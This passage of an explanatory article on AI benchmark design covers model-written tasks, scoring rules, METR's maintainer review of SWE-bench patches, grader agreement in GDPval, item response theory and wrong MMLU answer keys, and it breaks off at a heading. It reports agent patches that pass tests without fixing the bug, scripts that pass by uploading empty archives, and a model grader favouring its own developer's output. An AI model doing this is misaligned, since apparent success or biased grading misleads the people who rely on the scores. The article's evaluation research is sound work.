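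Model-written questions may also test simpler skills than the designer requested, according to earlier research cited in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026). The study therefore included 10,389 existing questions that people had written for readers, and checked whether its results held on those too. Model-written tasks can also be less realistic. In a small comparison of three sets of web tasks, people rated GTA's the least realistic, at 1.53 out of 3, although they rated it highest for overall quality.

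### Letting a program supply the answer

Difficulty is easier to control when a model chooses the settings and an ordinary program makes the tasks. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for arithmetic puzzles, puzzles about objects moving on a grid, and airline customer service tasks. In the arithmetic puzzles, the program applies a chain of operations to a number, and the solver must work out the operations from the first and last numbers. The chain the program applied is a known correct answer, however hard the puzzle is.

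The designer model picks settings such as the length of the chain or the size of the grid. The program generates a small test, another model takes it, and the designer model receives the score and picks new settings, for ten rounds. With GPT-5 choosing the settings, the final tests missed the target score by an average of 9 points on the arithmetic task, 5 on the grid task and 13 on the airline task. A search that varied the settings at random missed by 13, 8 and 21 points. The researchers repeated each experiment only three times and the results varied widely, so the size of GPT-5's advantage is uncertain.

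This approach can also work for office tasks. *Anchor* (2026) describes 300 generated tasks, such as planning production, in business-management software. Tasks with more manufacturing orders, purchase orders or suppliers were harder for every model tested.

Generated tasks also make memorisation less useful, since the program can change the numbers every time. A developer can still train a model on thousands of tasks from the same template, and the score may then be a poor predictor of how well the model does other work. Someone still has to decide whether the template resembles anything people need done.

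*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) has the language model do more of the writing. The model first writes a clear customer service task, and an agent checks that it is solvable. The model then makes the task harder, for example by making the customer's request ambiguous, without changing the correct sequence of actions. Checking the clear version first helps distinguish a hard task from a broken one. But an ambiguous request may have several reasonable answers, so the harder version also needs to be checked.

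### Models as reviewers

Models may be more useful for checking tasks that people have written. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the instructions and tests for 206 coding tasks that earlier audits and agent results had classified. They flagged a task only if both models classified its tests as too strict. This method caught 89% of the tasks that human auditors had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. These last two figures are less certain because a full benchmark may contain more borderline cases than the 206 tasks did.

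An unfair test is easier to notice than an acceptable answer missing from an answer key, because a reviewer can point to the line of code that makes up the test. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing answers, or about three times as often after subtracting false alarms. A designer could therefore use a model to look for unfair tests, but shouldn't take its approval as proof that a key is complete.

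### Why some benchmarks want human-written instructions

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents work better with "skills", which are written guides to a kind of task. It requires people to write the task instructions. Contributors may use a model to improve the wording, but a person must be responsible for the final version. Submissions go through an AI-text detector and need a human label. The designers also reject made-up scenarios and purely synthetic data, and they want the difficulty to come from the problem rather than from confusing instructions. They kept 87 of 400 submissions.

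They also tested guides written by the agents themselves. Guides chosen by people raised three agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points. With guides they had written themselves, the same agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no guide. Sometimes the agent never found its own guide, and sometimes the guide stated false information as if it were certain. The experiment didn't test model-written task instructions, but it gives some reason to doubt a model's account of how to do specialised work.

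Terminal-Bench's contributors object to the way models write instructions. Bercovich describes the typical AI draft as verbose, over-structured and seemingly written to help the agent succeed. People rarely write a full page of precise requirements for an agent, so when a task comes with one, he suspects that a model wrote it and nobody checked the details. Such instructions can be clear but wrong. He accepts AI drafts if a person edits them heavily.

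Bercovich thinks AI is very good at reviewing tasks, but he says tasks get worse when the author also uses AI to answer the review. Suppose a task asks an agent to speed up a slow database search. The AI review returns questions about how fast the search must be, what should happen if the database is empty, and which format the report should use. The author uses AI to add a sentence for each point, and the next review returns three more questions. Every change is defensible, but the task moves further from anything a database engineer would be asked to do, and neither the reviews nor the revisions address whether the task is worth including.

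An author who understands the work can reject a model's bad suggestion. For example, Bercovich recalls feedback from a model that one task's instructions were insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

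## Whether the scoring rule rewards the result people need

A task can describe real work accurately and still reward the wrong result, whoever wrote it. One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from the company Mercor, asks an agent to write a script that uploads a file of user records, `users.csv`, to simulated cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals.

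In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) wrote three faulty versions of this script. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. One extra check comparing the rows caught all three, and the correct script still passed.

Hua and colleagues distinguish the required work product, which the next person or system needs, from the evaluated result, the part the scoring rule checks. In this task, the required product includes a faithful copy of the records, but the evaluated result is only a file that looks right.

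They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this kind, in which agents connect business and cloud services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main deliverable that depended on the source data. In 10 they checked some of it, and in three they checked none. In those last 13 tasks, an agent could therefore alter established data and still pass. In one case, a script passes all 14 tests by uploading an empty archive and reporting zero tickets, without ever contacting the ticketing system.

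The tests were usually thorough when the result was a single record or value but incomplete when it was a collection, probably because checking a whole table takes more thought than checking one ticket, which takes a line of code.

Hua and colleagues ran faulty scripts for only two of the tasks and judged the others from the test code. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25. The audit shows that wrong work could pass, but not how often agents submit it, so it doesn't measure how much the scores are inflated. An agent is unlikely to scramble email addresses, but it could easily leave an archive empty after a failed connection.

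Hua and colleagues call an unchecked requirement an evaluation gap only if the task or the benchmark's own claims include it. Otherwise it is a scope boundary. For example, one GDPval task has the model build a risk-assessment tool for people who review grant applications. In a real office, somebody would sign off on the tool and file it, but neither the task nor OpenAI's claims cover that step, so omitting it limits what the score means without making the score wrong.

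### Four ways to score the same work

Suppose a charity wants a spreadsheet that shows how much it spent on travel last year and that its auditors can follow. A benchmark designer could score an agent's work on this task in four ways.

Exact match compares the total with a recorded answer. This takes little effort and is consistent. In *QuantEval* (2026), a finance benchmark, automatic marking agreed with experts on more than 95% of sampled questions with definite answers, and most of the disagreements involved rounding or picking out the final answer. But an agent can reach the right total through two mistakes that cancel out, or without doing the work at all. Hua and colleagues describe a question about US defence spending in OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark presented as a test of reasoning from documents. The scoring covers only the final number, so a model that had memorised it would get full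 credit without opening a document.

Automated tests could open the charity's spreadsheet and check that every row matches a receipt. They can cover many properties at once, but only those the test author thought of and could express in code, and nobody has a good way to code a check for whether auditors can follow the spreadsheet.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a person or a language model applies. It can include a criterion such as "explains why reimbursed trips are left out", but an answer earns no points for anything the rubric's author forgot. The public rubric for the grant-review tool has 54 points and covers headings, length and citations, but it omits the prompt's requirement that the tool work for every type of applicant.

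Rubrics can also weight their criteria wrongly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench and found that 10 tended to give more points to the less essential criteria. However, a panel of five expert personas simulated by a language model decided which criteria were essential, and it may have been wrong about some of the 10 rubrics.

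In an expert comparison, someone who does this work for a living picks the better of two spreadsheets. An expert can notice a fault that nobody predicted, but the method is slow, and the better spreadsheet may still be unusable.

| Method | What it checks | Bad work it can accept | Good work it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The final answer | A right answer from a wrong method | A right answer in an unexpected form |
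| Automated tests | Properties the author could code | Work that fails in untested cases or is hard to maintain | A solution built differently from the author's |
| Rubric | Listed criteria, by weight | Work with a serious fault that isn't listed | A sound approach the rubric doesn't mention |
| Expert comparison | The whole deliverable | Work with a hidden error, or the better of two poor pieces | Work in a style the grader dislikes |

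### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared two scoring rules on patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. It asked maintainers of the projects whether they would merge the patches. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know who had written which. This matters because people seem to judge AI-written code more harshly when they know its origin. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said how willing they would be to accept test-passing changes without further explanation. For changes that tidy code without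 altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept them from an AI than from a human, and 21 were more willing. The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the difference.

METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers disagree about details, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The human patches all pass the automated tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

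After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Based on the study's averages, the gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the standard error implies, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

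#### Why they said no

Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without fixing the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

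Of these rejections, those for poor style are closer to what Hua and colleagues call a scope boundary, because SWE-bench's issues require a repair but don't specify a style. A patch that passes without repairing the bug reveals an evaluation gap, because repairing the bug is the task.

The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, so The Decoder overstated the result when it reported that about half of the passing solutions would "never" get merged. When a patch is too long, a reviewer usually tells the human programmer, who then shortens it. METR says that better prompting or feedback could probably fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

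Merge rates are often higher in live projects, where revision is possible. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged between 43% and 83% of agents' pull requests, depending on the agent. These rates aren't directly comparable with METR's, because people chose which tasks to give the agents, and those tasks included documentation as well as bug fixes.

The review was artificial in other ways. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, which may have made them more cautious. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

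METR found only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers is rising more slowly than test scores. It estimated a difference of 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap between acceptance and test scores may differ for current models.

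### Too strict and too lenient at once

METR found that SWE-bench Verified accepts unusable work, while OpenAI found that it rejects good work. Both findings can be right because they come from different samples. OpenAI audited problems that its model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed, which can't include wrongly rejected ones.

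METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected work on only one issue. With so small a sample, the true share of issues with wrongly rejected work could be as high as about 19%. METR also counted a rejection as wrong only if a maintainer would have merged the patch, whereas OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that reject working code. A patch that works but is badly written could therefore count as wrongly rejected by OpenAI's standard and rightly rejected by METR's.

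*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from GitHub in the same way. Two language models looked for tests that might reject correct fixes. A suspected test counted only if an agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue, ran it and saw it fail. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test.

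Tests that rejected correct fixes were concentrated in the kind of tasks OpenAI had examined. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had one, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Tests also accepted wrong patches, which made up 26.1% of those that passed on a cleaned-up set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that each was wrong by running a script that showed it broke something that had worked before.

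Language models decided whether an alternative fix was reasonable, so the 55% depends partly on their judgement. Repairing the tasks gave better evidence. After Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to a task's instructions, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. It did no better when retested on tasks they had left unchanged.

Stricter tests can catch more wrong patches but also reject more valid ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to half of SWE-bench Verified's problems. The new tests rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-ABS* treats the rejected patches as wrong. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that additional tests can also reject valid alternatives, so part of the fall may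 be unfair.

#### Why the errors don't cancel out

It would be convenient if wrongly accepted patches made up for wrongly rejected ones. Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro (24% of correct solutions rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted) show why they generally don't. If a model truly solves a share *p* of the tasks, and these rates apply to every model, then

score = 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*)

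A model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 62.5%, and one that solves 40% scores 35.5%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 27. The two errors cancel out only for a model that solves about 26% of the tasks. Even that model gets credit for some tasks it failed and none for some it solved, which would mislead anyone trying to learn from its mistakes.

According to VentureBeat, Datacurve used a language model to judge whether solutions to 30 tasks were correct, so the exact rates are doubtful. The rates probably also differ between models. A model that has memorized the original code will use the expected function names and have fewer correct solutions rejected, which could change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores.

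### Verifiers built from one solution

An author who writes a new task can make the same mistake as a programmer whose tests call `get_annotation` by name. Suppose the task is to draw up a week's rota for eight nurses, with no day shift straight after a night shift. The author writes a program that finds a rota, saves the result and makes the verifier compare every submission with it. Many other rotas may obey the rules, but the verifier will reject them all. The author's own solution always passes, so running it doesn't expose the mistake.

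Bercovich traces this fault to authors who work backwards from their own answer instead of starting from the instructions. Some of their tests check for a particular software library that the task never required. Artificial data makes the mistake easier to make, because the author knows the rule that generated the data and may not notice that other rules also fit the files.

Correct solutions often differ from the author's. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed from the developer's version, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

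The rota's author could fix the verifier by having it check each answer against the rules. Bercovich thinks it is usually simpler to tighten the instructions until only the accepted answers fit, since verifiers are the hard part. Tighter instructions work when the problem is a missing function name. For the rota, the author would have to invent preferences until only one answer remained, and the task would no longer resemble the job. The remedy often fails even in coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 tasks, nearly always by adding to the instructions, and only 184 passed their checks afterwards.

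To find the fault, the author needs a second correct solution that differs from the first, like those Zhang and colleagues had agents write. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a procedure that checks for both kinds of error. It runs the tests on deliberately broken versions of the reference solution, which should fail. It also compares the test results with a separate review of what each solution does, and revises the tests if the two disagree.

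Rubrics can have the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, recommends treating an expert's marking sheet as a reference rather than the only right answer. A student who makes a winning argument that the examiner hadn't considered should still get the marks.

### When the experts disagree

Expert comparison avoids most of these problems. A nurse manager, for example, can see that a rota works even if it is unfamiliar. GDPval relies on graders from the relevant occupation, who see the request and reference files and rank unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

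Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often the graders agreed by giving each judgement a value *H*: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

agreement = 1 − |*H*<sub>1</sub> − *H*<sub>2</sub>|

Agreement between two experts counts as 0 if they make opposite choices and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other has a preference. The experts averaged 71%, which is closer to the 50% that two graders would average by tossing coins to pick a winner than to full agreement.

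Agreement also depends on how one-sided the contest is. If a weak model loses 90% of its comparisons, two graders who picked winners at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the less capable models, and explain that their work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some of the higher agreement may be due to chance.

The graders may disagree because one of them missed something, such as a wrong formula on the fourth sheet of a workbook. In that case, a professional standard exists, but the graders apply it imperfectly. Or they may want different things, as when one competent lawyer wants a memo to give a short answer and another wants a full account of the risks. Then there is no single expert standard for a model to meet, and "as good as an expert" means that an expert chosen at random is about as likely to prefer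 the model's work as a colleague's.

GDPval's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A designer could test them by showing each grader the other's reasons and asking both to judge again. A grader who had overlooked the wrong formula would presumably change their mind, but the lawyer who likes short memos might not.

Each model produced three deliverables for each of the 220 public tasks, and three graders judged each deliverable, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Averaging these makes the overall score much steadier than any single judgement, but it can't remove a preference that most graders share. Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked first, did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A prompt focused mostly on checking formatting raised GPT-5's win rate by five points.

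The senior bankers who advised on *BankerToolBench* (2026) wanted technical correctness to count for much more than presentation, so its rubric scores matched other bankers' blind preferences better on accuracy than on formatting. A bank that cares mainly about correct figures would learn more from that rubric than from bankers' overall preferences, even though both come from professionals.

#### An automated stand-in

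Expert grading is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Because the experts often disagreed, coming close to their rate of agreement is only weak evidence that the grader can replace them. The grader also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own output. An outsider who used it to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's would therefore be relying on it where it is least trustworthy.

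Overall agreement among human raters can also hide disputes over individual items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as judges of software writing, such as the short messages that programmers attach to code changes. The human raters disagreed substantially on nearly half of those messages, despite their overall agreement. Researchers usually combine the human ratings into a median and measure how closely the model matches it. On disputed items this can make a model look better than people, because the median smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others, the best models from the original studies did worse than people overall.

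GDPval's 71% and 66% both come from comparing individual judgements, so they avoid that problem. But they don't show whether the disagreement is spread evenly across occupations or concentrated in certain ones, where the automated grader might be of little use.

#### Losing isn't the same as unusable

Even if the experts agreed perfectly, a win rate wouldn't show how bad the losing work was, which an employer needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the experts thought GPT-5's work was better.

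Many of the losses were therefore usable work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a mistaken diagnosis. A catastrophic deliverable counts the same in the win rate as a sound report that is slightly less detailed than the professional's. A manager deciding whether someone must check every document before it goes to a client would need the 3% figure more than the win rate.

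## Checking what a finished benchmark measures

The answers a group of models gives on a benchmark are evidence about the questions as well as the models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that evaluators routinely discard this evidence after adding up the scores. Total scores don't show whether two models that both scored 70% succeeded on quite different questions, whether 50 questions have the wrong answer recorded, or whether a test of bias mostly measures careful reading.

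### How one question separates models

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both on a scale where the average model is usually at 0. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

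On a question with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5, an average model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%. For a model with an ability of 2, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. The table compares this question with two others of the same difficulty.

| Model's ability | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 43% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% | 18% |

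The question with *a* = 0.3 hardly distinguishes the models. Better models do worse on the one with *a* = −1.5, and a common cause of this pattern is a wrong answer key. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, but the key lists C. Weak models guess, and some of them pick C and get the point, while strong models correctly answer B and lose it.

A negative *a* is a reason to check the question, but it doesn't prove the question is faulty. The wording may contain an ambiguity that only strong models notice, or the estimate may come from too few models. Multiple-choice questions also need a third parameter for lucky guesses. With four options, this would raise the average model's chance of answering the first question correctly from 18% to about 39%.

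Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data these methods were designed for. A national school exam has many thousands of candidates, who mostly learned separately. OpenEval, a public archive of individual benchmark results, has 11 to 252 models per dataset. Many models are also closely related, so a mistake shared by ten versions of one model is not ten independent pieces of evidence. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a search for mislabelled questions, dealt with this by choosing 114 models so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers.

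### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered them from free online sources, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. The students who selected the virology questions didn't have to be virologists, though the original question writers may have been.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of 5,700 MMLU questions, released as MMLU-Redux. It estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions, or roughly 900, contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors. We would expect this if nobody with the right training had reviewed them, but the students who collected the questions may instead have used a bad source.

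A newer check compares the answer key with the models' own answers. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

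One of the 63 questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. In the answer key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts what a country produces, and an import doesn't change that.

The MMLU-Redux reviewers had already corrected 34 of the 69 disputed keys, so 29 of the wrong keys were newly found. But the reviewers had also corrected 51 other keys in this set that the models didn't unanimously oppose. Looking for keys that all the models opposed therefore caught only 40% of the 85 errors already known.

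This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many wrong keys there are altogether. If the models catch 40% of all wrong keys, as they did with the known ones, their 63 catches imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The two checks together found 114, which leaves about 44. The real number is probably higher, since people and models are both more likely to notice blatant mistakes. (The 6.49% also covers faults other than wrong keys, such as unclear questions.)

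#### When agreement is misleading

Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, whereas unrelated errors would have matched about 26% of the time. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI candidates answered questions from several medical benchmarks. Their unanimous answers were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three of the benchmarks and 79% of the time on the hardest. Faulty answer keys may account for some of these errors, but they are unlikely to explain a rate as high as 79%.

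Yue and Vance got such good results partly because MMLU is now easy for models. If models that almost never miss a question all disagree with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. On a benchmark that models mostly fail, the same disagreement may only mean that they share a misconception. The method is therefore least reliable on the hardest tests, where wrong keys do the most damage and checking them takes the most expert time.

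A designer can still use shared failures to decide which questions to check first. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in 12 models, Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 answer keys without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude had criticised. Faults remained after this review in 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed, and in none of the 60 that all 12 had solved. Only 18 of the 65 had a plainly wrong key. Most of the rest were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good.

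### Which abilities drive the score

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still measure something other than what its designers intended. To investigate this, researchers look for groups of questions on which the same models tend to succeed, because those questions may depend on the same ability.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released a tool of this kind in September 2026. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* extends item response theory to several abilities at once. With two abilities, the standard form of the model is

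P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*<sub>1</sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub> − *d*)))

Each model now has two abilities, each question has a discrimination for each ability, and *d* reflects how hard the question is. Ai2 fitted its version to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. Ai2 didn't give the program these labels, but the two main dimensions the program found matched safety and general reasoning. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions.

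Most benchmarks matched the dimension their designers intended, but BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, was much closer to reasoning than to safety. Desai and colleagues had found something similar by comparing rankings, whereas Ai2's analysis works question by question. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model must both keep track of who is who and avoid assumptions about age.

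In an invented example, a question has a discrimination of 0.3 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, with *d* = 0. A model that is one unit above average on safety and one unit below average on reasoning has a 23% chance of answering correctly. A model with the opposite profile has a 77% chance. A buyer who used this question to choose the safer model would probably choose the less safe one.

Ai2 also found that a single benchmark can measure a mixture of things. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Results on its questions about things like phishing emails correlated with safety, but results on its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, correlated with it much less strongly. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed HarmBench results from a different set of models and also concluded that a single underlying ability doesn't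 explain them.

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or break into a computer. In Ai2's scoring, a model does well by refusing or not knowing, and models that reasoned better got lower scores. An auditor who treated every negative relationship between score and ability as a sign of a bad answer key would throw out questions that are working as intended.

Ai2 says these findings don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed, which is fair, because people have to decide what to call the patterns the program finds. A dimension on which models refuse phishing requests might be "safety" or a general readiness to refuse. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests to catch models that refuse too much, but Ai2 found that success on those requests was more closely associated with reasoning.

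#### Separating size from ability

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a model's size can produce the same pattern as a general ability. Kearns tried to separate size from ability in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using results for 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm.

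Models that scored high on one of the 19 parts tended to score high on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. The average was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the variation that model size could predict. In an ordinary factor analysis, which explains correlations by a small number of hidden abilities, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Other researchers have called a factor like this general ability, but Kearns thinks it is mostly a stand-in for model size, which could predict 47% of its variation.

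His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence each ability directly and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With these changes, two large factors replaced the dominant one. The first accounted for 41% of the shared variation and was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects. The second accounted for 36% and was strongest on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement. A third, with 14%, was strongest on puzzles that require a model to keep track of several steps. The ordinary analysis had also found a smaller factor that was strongest on much the same tasks as this third one.

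This is a more useful description than "general ability", but it seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve rather than from including size. Kearns also tried the curve without size, and the factors were nearly the same (41%, 37% and 14%).

The general factor can be real even if model size predicts it. Hours of practice predict how well people play the piano, and their skill is still real. Model size may be a cause of general ability. If so, an analysis that removes the effect of size also removes some of the ability.

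Kearns then tested whether his estimates could predict scores on a part of the benchmark that he had left out. He fitted the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. His method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main existing method and 3.56 for size alone. It did better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 parts, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single part.

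#### What no benchmark includes

Methods like these can only analyze the evidence that existing benchmarks provide. If none of Ai2's 16 benchmarks requires a model to identify when a client has asked for the wrong thing, the analysis can't produce a dimension for that skill, even if it includes more models or another benchmark with the same omission.

All of Kearns's tasks were also multiple choice, so skill at choosing between options could contribute to every score and look like part of a general ability. He acknowledges that the tasks are contrived and says they don't support any conclusions about safety. To find out what all the benchmarks leave out, researchers have to compare them with the work itself, as Wang and colleagues did with their map of occupations.

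### Are rankings enough?

All these faults would matter less if people used benchmarks only to rank models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues this in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and accepts most of the usual complaints about them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

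Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers ranked models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the order largely agreed with the order on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. They also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy, however, changed between datasets, even similar ones. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not measurements of individual models.

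Model rankings can also stay the same despite wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a 2021 study of ten datasets, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with 6% wrong in ImageNet's validation set. Correcting or removing the wrong labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change how the models ranked.

When annotators are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect only one label per example, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The arithmetic supports this counterintuitive advice.

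Suppose a designer can collect 3,000 judgements on true-or-false questions, and annotators are wrong one time in ten. With one judgement per question, the benchmark has 3,000 questions and about 10% of its answer keys are wrong. With three judgements per question and a majority vote, it has 1,000 questions and 2.8% of its keys are wrong. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong at random, the expected gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A real gap of five points becomes 4.0 points on the larger benchmark and 4.7 on the smaller one. But chance variation is about 1.7 times as large on the smaller benchmark, because it has a third as many questions. The larger benchmark is therefore more likely to rank the two models correctly.

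Recent results for language models partly agree with this. *From Small to Large* removed the 125 faulty questions it had found, and every model's accuracy rose by two or three points. The ranking of the 12 models stayed the same, except that two models were no longer tied. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam also changed the scores much more than the ranking.

If a benchmark is used only to rank models, it hardly matters whether students or specialists wrote the questions, and the designer should spend money on more questions rather than better ones. Authorship matters much more for a claim such as "this model does the work of a professional", which depends on the score itself and on what the questions contain. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists repaired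 or excluded faulty questions. Anyone relying on the first score would have badly underestimated the model, even if its rank was correct.

#### Where the ranking argument fails

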